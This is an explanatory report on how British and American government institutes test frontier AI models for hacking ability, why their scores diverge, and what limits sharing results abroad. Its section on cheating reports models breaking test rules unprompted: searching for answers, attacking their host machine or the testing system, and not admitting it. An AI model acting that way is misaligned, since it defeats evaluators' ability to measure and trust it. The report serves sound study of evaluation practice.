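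In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used a harder test it had built from 285 capture-the-flag tasks on a platform run by Arizona State University. GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Opus 4.6 scored 46%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%, the same as the small American model GPT-5.4 mini. The DeepSeek score is less certain than the others because CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks and estimated its results on the rest.

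CAISI then combined hacking with software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning to get a single ability score for each model. It used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI reports ability in points, as in the Kimi K3 assessment, and 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek has a 50% chance.

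On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek had reported that its model matched American models only two months old. CAISI's job includes promoting American AI, which raises the suspicion that it picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly. CAISI says it chose the tests before it saw the results. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

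That is a good answer, and the British results give it some support. UK AISI, which has less stake in the race between American and Chinese companies, also found DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly behind, by five months on short hacking tasks and by more on the range. The five-month figure isn't directly comparable with CAISI's eight months, which covers five subjects.

NIST also lists CAISI assessments of GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. Both came after release.

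### The Zero Energy range

By the summer of 2026 the best models were finishing The Last Ones so often that UK AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

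In earlier ranges, the designers built in a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no such route, so the model had to find weaknesses that its testers didn't know about.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though UK AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

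A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all twelve of twelve attempts about one time in twenty, so twelve successes do not prove that a model always succeeds. Even a 78% success rate would be remarkable on a network that UK AISI had expected to remain difficult for much longer.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. It typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. Many headlines gave the time of its single best run, which took just over five hours and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objected to coverage that compared those five hours with the five months spent building the network, because designing a network and attacking it are different jobs. UK AISI has published a human time for The Last Ones but not for Zero Energy.

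UK AISI was most struck that the models formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before OpenAI launched it. That was enough time only because UK AISI could run several attempts at once. The test suggests that British access to unreleased American models had at least partly resumed after the reported White House reversal in October. GPT-5.6 Sol had been on sale since July, but it is less clear whether the runs with GPT-6 Astra came before or after its release.

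OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety rules. A model meets that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. UK AISI said its results supported the rating. They fit the second criterion better than the first, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network.

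A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. UK AISI treats the result as if the attacker already had a foothold in the network. The next version of the test will test breaking in from outside separately from moving around inside, which should show how much the mistake helped the models.

The result covers only one company's models, so nobody can yet say whether Anthropic's or Google's would do as well. UK AISI plans to test other companies' models on the same range.

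### Test networks and real ones

Nobody was defending the ranges, which is their most important difference from a real company. After the Mythos test in April, UK AISI promised ranges with active monitoring and people or software responding to attacks as they happen. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but still no security team, so UK AISI has only partly kept that promise.

A real attacker often has to stay hidden for days, so a method that works in 15 hours on an unmonitored network may be useless if a defender notices it in the first ten minutes. The Zero Energy results don't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do lasting damage. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud services, which left fewer things to attack but also less to search through.

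UK AISI accepts these limits but describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that succeeds might do more with better tools or more time. The tests probably understate what the models can do on an undefended network, but they could still overstate what the models would do to a bank with a good security team.

The public versions of these models also have safeguards, which UK AISI had OpenAI switch off for its tests. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter limits on help with hacking and kept a more permissive version for approved security users.

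Outside the tests, Martin (2026) wrote in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials were still seeing many more flaws but no matching increase in attackers' use of them, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

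Three weeks later, however, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency blamed freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses. The tools made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked before.

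So the harm to date looks rather different from the ability UK AISI measured on Zero Energy. Attackers are hurting companies through ordinary weaknesses the companies haven't fixed, which doesn't take a model that can do original research. The price of an open model may matter more to these attackers than how well the best closed model does on the hardest range. The British estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap is therefore at least as useful to defenders as the Zero Energy result.

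Repairs rose before attacks did, partly because finding a flaw is not enough to exploit it. When a model finds a flaw, the software maker can use the information to repair it, but an attacker still has to turn the information into something that works against a particular target. In October alone, the project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws.

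The institutes' tests mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws, rather than how well it finds them. In the first part of the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers told the model where the flaw was. A capture-the-flag task requires both skills, but the score doesn't show which one a failed model lacked. UK AISI's search of its own research platform in July was closer to a test of finding flaws, and the institute fixed several real problems as a result. The search did not produce a score for comparing models.

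Getting better at finding software flaws should help defenders, but they can't always fix those flaws quickly. Dave Chismon, who is responsible for security architecture at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. A hospital has to check that a software fix won't disable its scanners before installing it, while an attacker can risk breaking things.

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the same day UK AISI published the results. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it urged every organisation to reassess how well it could withstand an attack. Britain's main advice since April has been to install updates promptly, control access and keep good records of network activity. None of these steps requires early access to a frontier model, and they would have been good advice before any of these tests.

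## Why two testers can get different results from the same model

A government that receives a test result from abroad needs to know whether its own testers would have got a similar one. The British and American institutes reached different conclusions about the hacking ability of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but they had set it different tasks. Scores can also differ when testers give the same model the same tasks. The International Network, a group of government AI institutes, has run three joint exercises that help explain why.

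### Three governments and one maths test

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have similar institutes but do not belong to it.

In the weeks before that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose public tests on which good models already scored well, because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise.

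On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in the Singaporean one.

The teams exchanged their code and the model's answers and reviewed them together. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their software picked out the final answer in different ways. A program that expects a bare number, for example, may mark "42 apples" as wrong. Once the teams had corrected these software problems, Singapore's score for the same model rose by more than six points, to 96.2%.

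The second test, SQuAD2.0, checks reading comprehension and includes questions the passage does not answer. This time the teams wrote different prompts on purpose. They used the F1 score, which penalises both wrong answers and missed ones.

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

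Nobody had made a mistake. The American score better shows what the model can do with a carefully written prompt, while the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get. The institutes found it more informative to report the range of scores across prompts than to pick one.

Only the American institute ran the third test, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The members concluded that native speakers should help write such tests. Their second exercise, in February 2025, tested models on conversational tasks in several languages.

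The pilot also identified causes that are harder to see. Two testers can download the same open-weight model but run slightly different versions because one has compressed it to fit cheaper hardware. With a closed model, the developer may have changed something between the two tests.

### Attempts and chance

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries. A tester who allows one attempt will report 30%. If another allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the chance of success is:

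1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

So one institute could report 30% and the other 97% for the same model. The 30% figure is useful to a company that wants the model to do a job reliably, and the 97% figure is useful to a bank worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

Readers need the results for each task to convert a model's average success rate per attempt into the share of tasks it solves at least once in several attempts. A model that always solves the same three tasks in ten and always fails the rest averages 30%, and extra attempts won't raise its score. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task has the same expected average, but it will probably solve more of the tasks if it gets extra attempts.

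Scores also depend on whether the model is told that an answer was wrong. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models could submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Scores rose by 9 percentage points without feedback and by 25 when the models were told whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is realistic for hacking but less so for a chemistry question that only an expert could mark.

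Even if two testers agree on all of this, chance can separate their scores. In the American half of the 2024 tests, o1 solved 18 of 40 hacking tasks, or 45%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.15

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate between about 30% and 60% on tasks of that kind. If a second institute had picked 40 similar tasks and reported 35%, it would not have contradicted the first. Comparing two models is more reliable when both attempt the same tasks, since neither can get an easier set, but a gap of two or three tasks is still weak evidence that one model is better.

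Repeating the same 40 tasks makes the score for those tasks more precise, but it doesn't show how the model would do on different ones. To halve the margin of error, the testers would need about four times as many tasks, or 160, which is a lot of work if specialists have to write them.

Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score is 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

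### The computing budget

Testers usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. Until recently the exact limit made little difference to agents' results, because agents tended to get stuck early and waste the remaining tokens.

That changed with the models of late 2025. UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, let models use far more tokens than usual on their private hacking tasks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

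UK AISI suggested that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points each time the token budget doubles. If two governments both treated 20% as the danger line, one testing at 2 million tokens would pass the model and one testing at 50 million would not.

The token limit changes time horizons even more. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks rises from about two hours to 14 hours when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The institute used the smaller budget when it estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. With the larger budget, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper, which would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months to roughly three, although the two estimates cover different periods.

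A low token limit reduces scores most on harder tasks, because they need more tokens. UK AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. No model could finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An institute that stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could finish it.

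Newer models also make better use of a large budget than older ones, so a tester who keeps the limit low to be fair to every model may understate how much the newest models have improved.

Extra computing doesn't always raise scores, though. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven collections of tasks. A larger token budget made almost no difference to scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. On two software engineering collections, raising the budget above the largest that testers commonly use added only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points.

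UK AISI's summary of this research reports a gain of about 25% on those software collections. The summary's baseline is a budget of 1 million tokens, whereas the paper's baselines are about 7 million and 16 million, by which point the models had already made most of their gains. A foreign official who read only one of the two could badly misjudge how much the budget matters.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish a curve showing the model's score at each token budget. This would greatly help other governments. A country that can only afford 5 million tokens per attempt, for example, could compare its result with the British score at the same budget. The curve need not cost much extra to produce, since one long run also shows how far the model had got at smaller budgets.

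Cost is a fairly weak reason to set a low token limit. UK AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost $5,000 per model. The specialists who check the results would probably cost far more.

### Models that cheat

A model can also get the right answer without doing the task. In July 2026, UK AISI reported on models that broke the rules of its hacking tests or went outside their scope to find a shortcut. Some searched the internet for the solution. Others attacked the computer they were running on instead of the target, or probed the testing software for the answer.

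Every model UK AISI checked tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of attempts for Anthropic's Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 67 of 475 attempts, so its margin of error is at least three points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% is not clearly lower.

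These are rates of attempted cheating. UK AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it reads transcripts by hand before publishing a score and knows of no published result inflated by cheating. But it describes the rates as a lower bound, because the AI monitor it used to find the attempts may have missed some.

Two testers who both notice a model cheating can still report different scores, because they may count the cheating differently. If a model finds the hidden string in 50 of 100 attempts but cheats in ten of those 50, a tester who accepts every correct string will report 50%. One who counts the ten as failures will report 40%, and one who discards them will report 44% (40 of 90). All three methods are defensible, although the first measures something other than hacking skill.

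Testers can't establish whether a model cheated just by asking it. Models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

Mistakes in the test can make this worse. UK AISI once accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system. The attempt failed, but an institute with weaker security might have recorded a success.

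METR also found that cheating significantly affected its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. A government that receives a score therefore needs to know whether and how the testers looked for cheating. If they didn't look, I would be somewhat suspicious of a high score on a hacking test.

### Agents in nine languages

The Network's third exercise, which it reported in July 2025, was its largest and its first to test agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant. The institutes again cared more about the method than the scores, and did not name the models.

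Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two models acted as agents and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. People then checked those judgments in their own languages.

The AI judges disagreed with the human judges in about 23% of cases for one model and 28% for the other. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. They also disagreed with each other. If one institute used an AI judge and another used people, the first could easily report a safer agent even if the agent behaved the same way in both tests.

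The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, whereas some pass rates in the earlier conversational exercise reached about 99%. This suggests that agents are less safe than chatbots, but doesn't prove it, because the models and topics were different. In English the agents passed about 40% of the time, only slightly more often than in other languages, and in some cases they did worse in English.

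The participants recommended defining each kind of failure clearly and testing the judge's instructions before relying on them. They also recommended checking an agent's actions as well as the outcome, since an agent that tries to leak a customer's data and fails because of a broken tool has not behaved safely.

UK AISI led the hacking part, working with Australia's institute and the European Commission's AI Office. They ran two open-weight models on two public sets of tasks. All three started with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each changed different settings to see the effect.

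One setting was temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Raising it made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Testing every model at the same temperature would therefore look fair but put one of them at a disadvantage. The participants suggested a quick trial on a few tasks to find good settings for each model before the full test.

The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A better model could probably have worked around these faults, but they may have lowered the scores. UK AISI had found similar problems in its own work. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, which found that faulty tools and refusals affected the quality of the results.

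In this exercise, doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. By the following March, UK AISI had shown that newer models did considerably better with much larger token budgets. The participants had warned that this might happen. Any agreed limit will need regular revision, and two institutes that use different editions of the same guidance may get different results.

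### What the members have agreed

In December 2025 members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and confirmed a new mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had earlier that year.

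The Network's members do not all want the same things from it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that American participation aims to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The UK, which coordinates the Network in 2026, talks more about building trust in AI. Members can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error, and their different aims haven't prevented that so far.

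UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Testers should decide what a test is for before running it, and choose settings that suit that purpose. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain the results are. They should describe each test separately, in enough detail for others to repeat it, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Tests should reflect real conditions and different languages and cultures.

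They left five questions open:

- whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm
- what to do first when money and staff are short
- how much to share about dangerous abilities
- how flexible a report template should be
- how to test a whole AI product rather than the model inside it

Most of these questions are still open. In July, when the Network met in Seoul, the Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes each published a proposed answer to one of them, but each answer is the view of a single member.

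The Network's joint guidance from the same month, *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), is more specific and addresses the disagreement over prompts in the 2024 pilot. It recommends that testers always mark answers in the same way, but allows different prompts for different models if testers want to see the best each can do. This is sensible, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about that model's ability.

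The guidance also warns against using the questions that count towards the final score to adjust prompts, which it calls one of the most common and serious mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final test.

That split is awkward for the small collections that governments often use. With 40 hacking tasks, it would leave eight to 12 for the final score, and a score based on ten tasks has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. NAAIMES describes the percentages only as a rule of thumb. Testers with a small collection would do better to practise on separate, similar tasks.

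More importantly, the guidance covers only automated tests of models, mainly exams with multiple-choice or open questions. It excludes agent tests, attacks on safeguards, studies of human users and the interpretation of results. Many of its recommendations also apply to agent tests, but the hacking tests that governments worry about most need further rules on tools, sandboxes and reliability. The members plan to work on agents next.

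### What a report must contain

ISED proposes that every report include at least the purpose, the method, the exact model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. Together with the Network's guidance and UK AISI's findings on computing budgets and cheating, this proposal suggests the following minimum for a report that another government will use.

| What the report should state | What it tells another government |
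|---|---|
| The purpose, and the kind of user or attacker the test represents | Whether the testers wanted the model's best performance or its typical one |
| The model version, who hosted it and which safeguards were active | Whether the result applies to the version on sale in its own country |
| Prompts, tools and settings | How hard the testers tried |
| The number of tasks and attempts, with results for each task | How large the margin of error is, and how much repeated attempts help |
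| Scores at several computing budgets | Whether the model was still improving when the test stopped |
| The marking method, and how often people agreed with it | Whether a lenient judge has raised the score |
| Cheating, refusals and faulty tasks, and how the testers counted them | Whether the score reflects the intended skill |
| The testers' links with the developer | Whether to ask for a second test |

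With this information, a foreign authority could reasonably use a British score without running its own tests. If an official learned only that a model had crossed a secret threshold, as in the American hacking review, they would not know by how much, at what budget or how reliably.

To repeat the test, the second team needs the tasks, the code, the full transcripts and access to the same version of the model. Testers often keep some of these private to avoid helping attackers or spoiling the test. ISED suggests that testers who withhold a set of questions should explain how they made and checked it, perhaps with a few invented examples. That would help another government judge the test, but not repeat it.

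Two institutes could check their set-ups more easily by first running the same tasks on an open-weight model that both can download, as the three governments did in 2024. If their scores differ, they can look for a fault like Singapore's before either has to test an unreleased model by its launch date.

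## Who may see the results, and what can be passed to other countries

A foreign government may be unable to get a copy of a test report, because the company that built the model, the security agencies that helped with the test and a partner institute may each object to sending the findings abroad. Some of the documents that would show who is entitled to object are secret, so that question can be only partly answered.

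### Who can hold a result back

The developer usually learns the result first. UK AISI gives companies its findings before launch, though it may leave out details that bear on national security. Executive Order 14409, the US order on hacking tests, directs agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate" (Federal Register), so the agencies could tell a company very little about its own model.

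A developer can pass on what it learns from the tests unless it has promised not to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described the institutes' work on their safeguards in more detail than the institutes did. A foreign authority that wants a result can therefore ask either the institutes or the developer, and the developer may be the better choice if the authority has legal power over it.

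Other parts of the government that ran the test may also see the results. UK AISI can inform ministers and the NCSC. CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which includes experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The experts' help probably improves the tests, but it also makes the results harder to share abroad. If the NSA supplied a hacking method, it would presumably have to agree before anyone described that method to a foreign government.

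The British and American institutes can share results with each other where their laws and contracts allow it. Sharing with a third country requires more permissions. Governments normally let whoever produced confidential information decide who else may receive it, so UK AISI would need American permission to give Canada information from CAISI. For a finding from a joint test, it might need permission from both the US government and the company whose model was tested.

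Test results are hardest to share with regulators. A company might not mind if a French research institute reads about a weakness in its model, but it would worry about an authority that could fine it for that weakness. CAISI is also supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, which gives it a reason to refuse to share results with foreign regulators. In practice, sharing with institutes but not regulators is hard because the European Commission's AI Office, which is a regulator, takes part in the International Network and would receive anything sent to every member.

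Publication avoids most of these problems, because any government can read a public report without asking. When UK AISI published its GPT-6.2 Astra results, regulators in other countries could read them on the same day as UK ministers. But a public report leaves out anything that would help an attacker, and it usually comes out after the model has launched.

### What the companies have agreed to

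The institutes' access agreements with the companies probably matter more than any law, but their full terms are not public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI's responsibilities, including its voluntary agreements with companies, are not written into US law. So CAISI has no legal duty to share its findings with anyone abroad, and no statute defines its right to do so.

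The companies have evidently accepted some sharing between the two institutes. When US AISI announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, it planned to work closely with UK AISI on giving the companies feedback. The joint tests followed within months. There is no similar public evidence that a company has agreed to let either institute pass unpublished results to a third country.

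Whether UK AISI can share its results depends largely on whether its agreement with the company protects only what the company hands over or also what the testers find out. Suppose a company lends UK AISI a helpful-only model, and the model completes 28 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack. UK AISI produced that score, so it could send it to the Canadian government if the contract covers only "information supplied by the company". If the contract covers "all results of the evaluation", UK AISI would need permission. Outsiders can't tell which wording the real agreements use, or whether they all use the same one.

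The executive order also does not specify whether its "nondisclosure requirements" cover the government's own findings. It applies those requirements, along with rules on confidentiality and intellectual property, to the government's access to a model. The White House has not published the framework that should contain the details.

An institute may also hold back a result it is legally free to share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies could withhold information from an institute that shares too much. Because access is voluntary, a company that objected to its treatment could refuse the institute access to its next model.

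### Trade secrets and freedom of information

The Trade Secrets Act is the American law most likely to stop a CAISI employee from sharing a result. Federal employees commit a crime under the Act if they disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations "to any extent not authorized by law". The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act has no general exception for friendly governments.

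However, it probably doesn't cover every test result. A CAISI report that a model had solved 30 of 40 hacking tasks would reveal little about how the company built the model. A description of the filters around the model and how they worked together would be much closer to a trade secret. The company can also consent to disclosure, which would normally resolve the problem.

Freedom-of-information laws govern requests from the public, so they are less of a barrier to sharing results with other countries than they may seem. The American law exempts properly classified information and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that such exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, so they would not prevent CAISI from volunteering a result to France.

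A foreign official, like anyone else, could also file a Freedom of Information Act request with NIST. But since 2002, the act has barred intelligence agencies, including the NSA, from releasing records to foreign governments in response to such requests. The NSA's director decides which models cross the hacking threshold, so a foreign government can't use the act to get the agency's records of those decisions.

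Americans have not had much success getting information either. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

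Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has similar exemptions. A department can refuse to release information that another party gave it in confidence if that party could sue over the disclosure. It can also withhold trade secrets and commercially sensitive information, but must first weigh the public interest in releasing them. Information that comes from GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, is exempt whatever the public interest. These exemptions let a department refuse requests from the public, but they don't stop a minister from sending a result to the German government.

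Britain has no close equivalent of the American Trade Secrets Act, but a company could sue the government for breach of confidence or ask a court to block a disclosure beforehand. The National Security Act 2023 made it a crime, with up to 14 years in prison, to disclose a trade secret without authority for the benefit of a foreign power, including a friendly government. The offence would cover an official who leaked a company's secrets to an ally, but not one who had permission to share them.

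In both countries, then, the law on commercial secrets mostly leads back to the company's consent and the unpublished agreements.

### Classification

Classification can prevent a result from being shared even when the company agrees to share it. Executive Order 13526, which set out the American rules in 2009, allows officials to classify information if its disclosure could be expected to damage national security. They may not classify information merely to prevent embarrassment, so they cannot withhold a result as secret only because an American company did poorly.

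The 2026 order requires a classified process for testing hacking ability, but it doesn't make every result secret. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator, took the order to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments. The text is less clear, because it leaves "such a determination" to the director just after a sentence about both the threshold and the sharing of assessments. The phrase fits the threshold better, because the order asks the agencies to "determine" the threshold.

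The order doesn't mention foreign governments, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the NSA can presumably still share findings with GCHQ through older intelligence arrangements. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a foreign government couldn't rely on it to demand test results.

Those older arrangements favour some countries over others. Australia, Canada and New Zealand are in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with Britain and the United States. France, Germany, Singapore and the European Commission are outside it and may have other agreements for handling secrets, but the process is longer and each release probably needs more persuasion.

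A secret result is also less useful to the country that receives it. Only staff with security clearance can read it, and they may be unable to pass a warning to the hospital or bank that needs it. A regulator would also struggle to use the result against a company, because regulators normally have to give reasons for their actions.

### Export controls

Export controls are more likely to block access to a model than the sharing of a report about it. The main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations, restrict "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They don't apply to published information. A table of a model's hacking scores would hardly help anyone build a controlled item, so it should normally fall outside the regulations.

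A full record of a successful attack is riskier to share because it may contain working attack code or show how to produce it. British and American rules both control some tools and know-how for breaking into computers, but make exceptions for reporting a software flaw to the people who can fix it and for responding to an attack. Whether a record can be shared could therefore depend on the purpose of sharing it as well as its contents.

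On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department went beyond controlling technical information and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to an Anthropic statement quoted by The Stack. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for everyone within hours. It called the decision a "misunderstanding" over evidence of a narrow way to bypass its safeguards.

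The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In a letter released by the U.S. Senate (2026), five Democratic senators objected to how the department had handled the matter. They asked which legal powers the administration would use in future and how it would avoid cutting off allied users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, saw the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

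UK AISI's testers are foreign nationals under American law, and the wording that Anthropic quoted made no exception for them. It covered use of the models, so it would not have stopped UK AISI from sharing results it already had. But UK AISI could not have run new tests to answer a partner's questions while the order was in force. UK AISI ran its July tests of Mythos 5, which led to the security incident, after the controls had ended.

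### The pause in American reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on hacking tests, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. There was no suggestion that CAISI had to stop sharing results privately with UK AISI.

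Politicians from both parties objected. On 26 June, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help later researchers and companies. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports and removing documents about the testing agreements with companies.

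CAISI still published some results after June, including the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July and an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August. Both models are Chinese. So either the pause wasn't a complete ban on publishing, or officials made exceptions. Yet the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI also changed how it wrote about American models. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave separate scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the written findings in the July report on Kimi K3 refer only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and give their average results. This is weak evidence of a rule against naming them, because UK AISI helped write the July report and the comparison was preliminary. But the change would make sense if officials wanted to publish the weaknesses of Chinese models without revealing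 much about American ones.

The administration's own AI plan told CAISI to assess whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the results. According to Khanna, CAISI had also stopped including such findings in its latest evaluations. If so, the change affected more than findings about hacking, although the institutes may not have had time for a broader test of Kimi K3.

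The reported reason for the pause has also become less convincing. The White House considered the framework complete on 3 August. If officials were only waiting for that, CAISI could have resumed its reports on American models in the autumn, but none had appeared by November. That month, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News.

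The joint reports of 2024 were online, so any government could read separate American and British results from testing the same model before its release. For leading American models, other governments now have only the British results, unless CAISI shares its own with them privately.

### What other countries have been promised

The International Network adopted a mission statement at its first meeting in November 2024. Its members agreed to share research findings, results from their own evaluations, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools, all "as appropriate". Each member decides what is appropriate, so it could share every test score or only its software and still keep to the agreement.

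Britain has also made separate agreements with several governments and institutes. The AI Security Institute has published short descriptions of most of them. The table is based on Britain's announcement of each one and includes the American agreement for comparison.

| Partner | Date | Methods and research | Test results | Access to models | Is the partner a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
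| France's Inria | February 2024 | Joint research on AI safety | Not specified | Not mentioned | No, a research institute |
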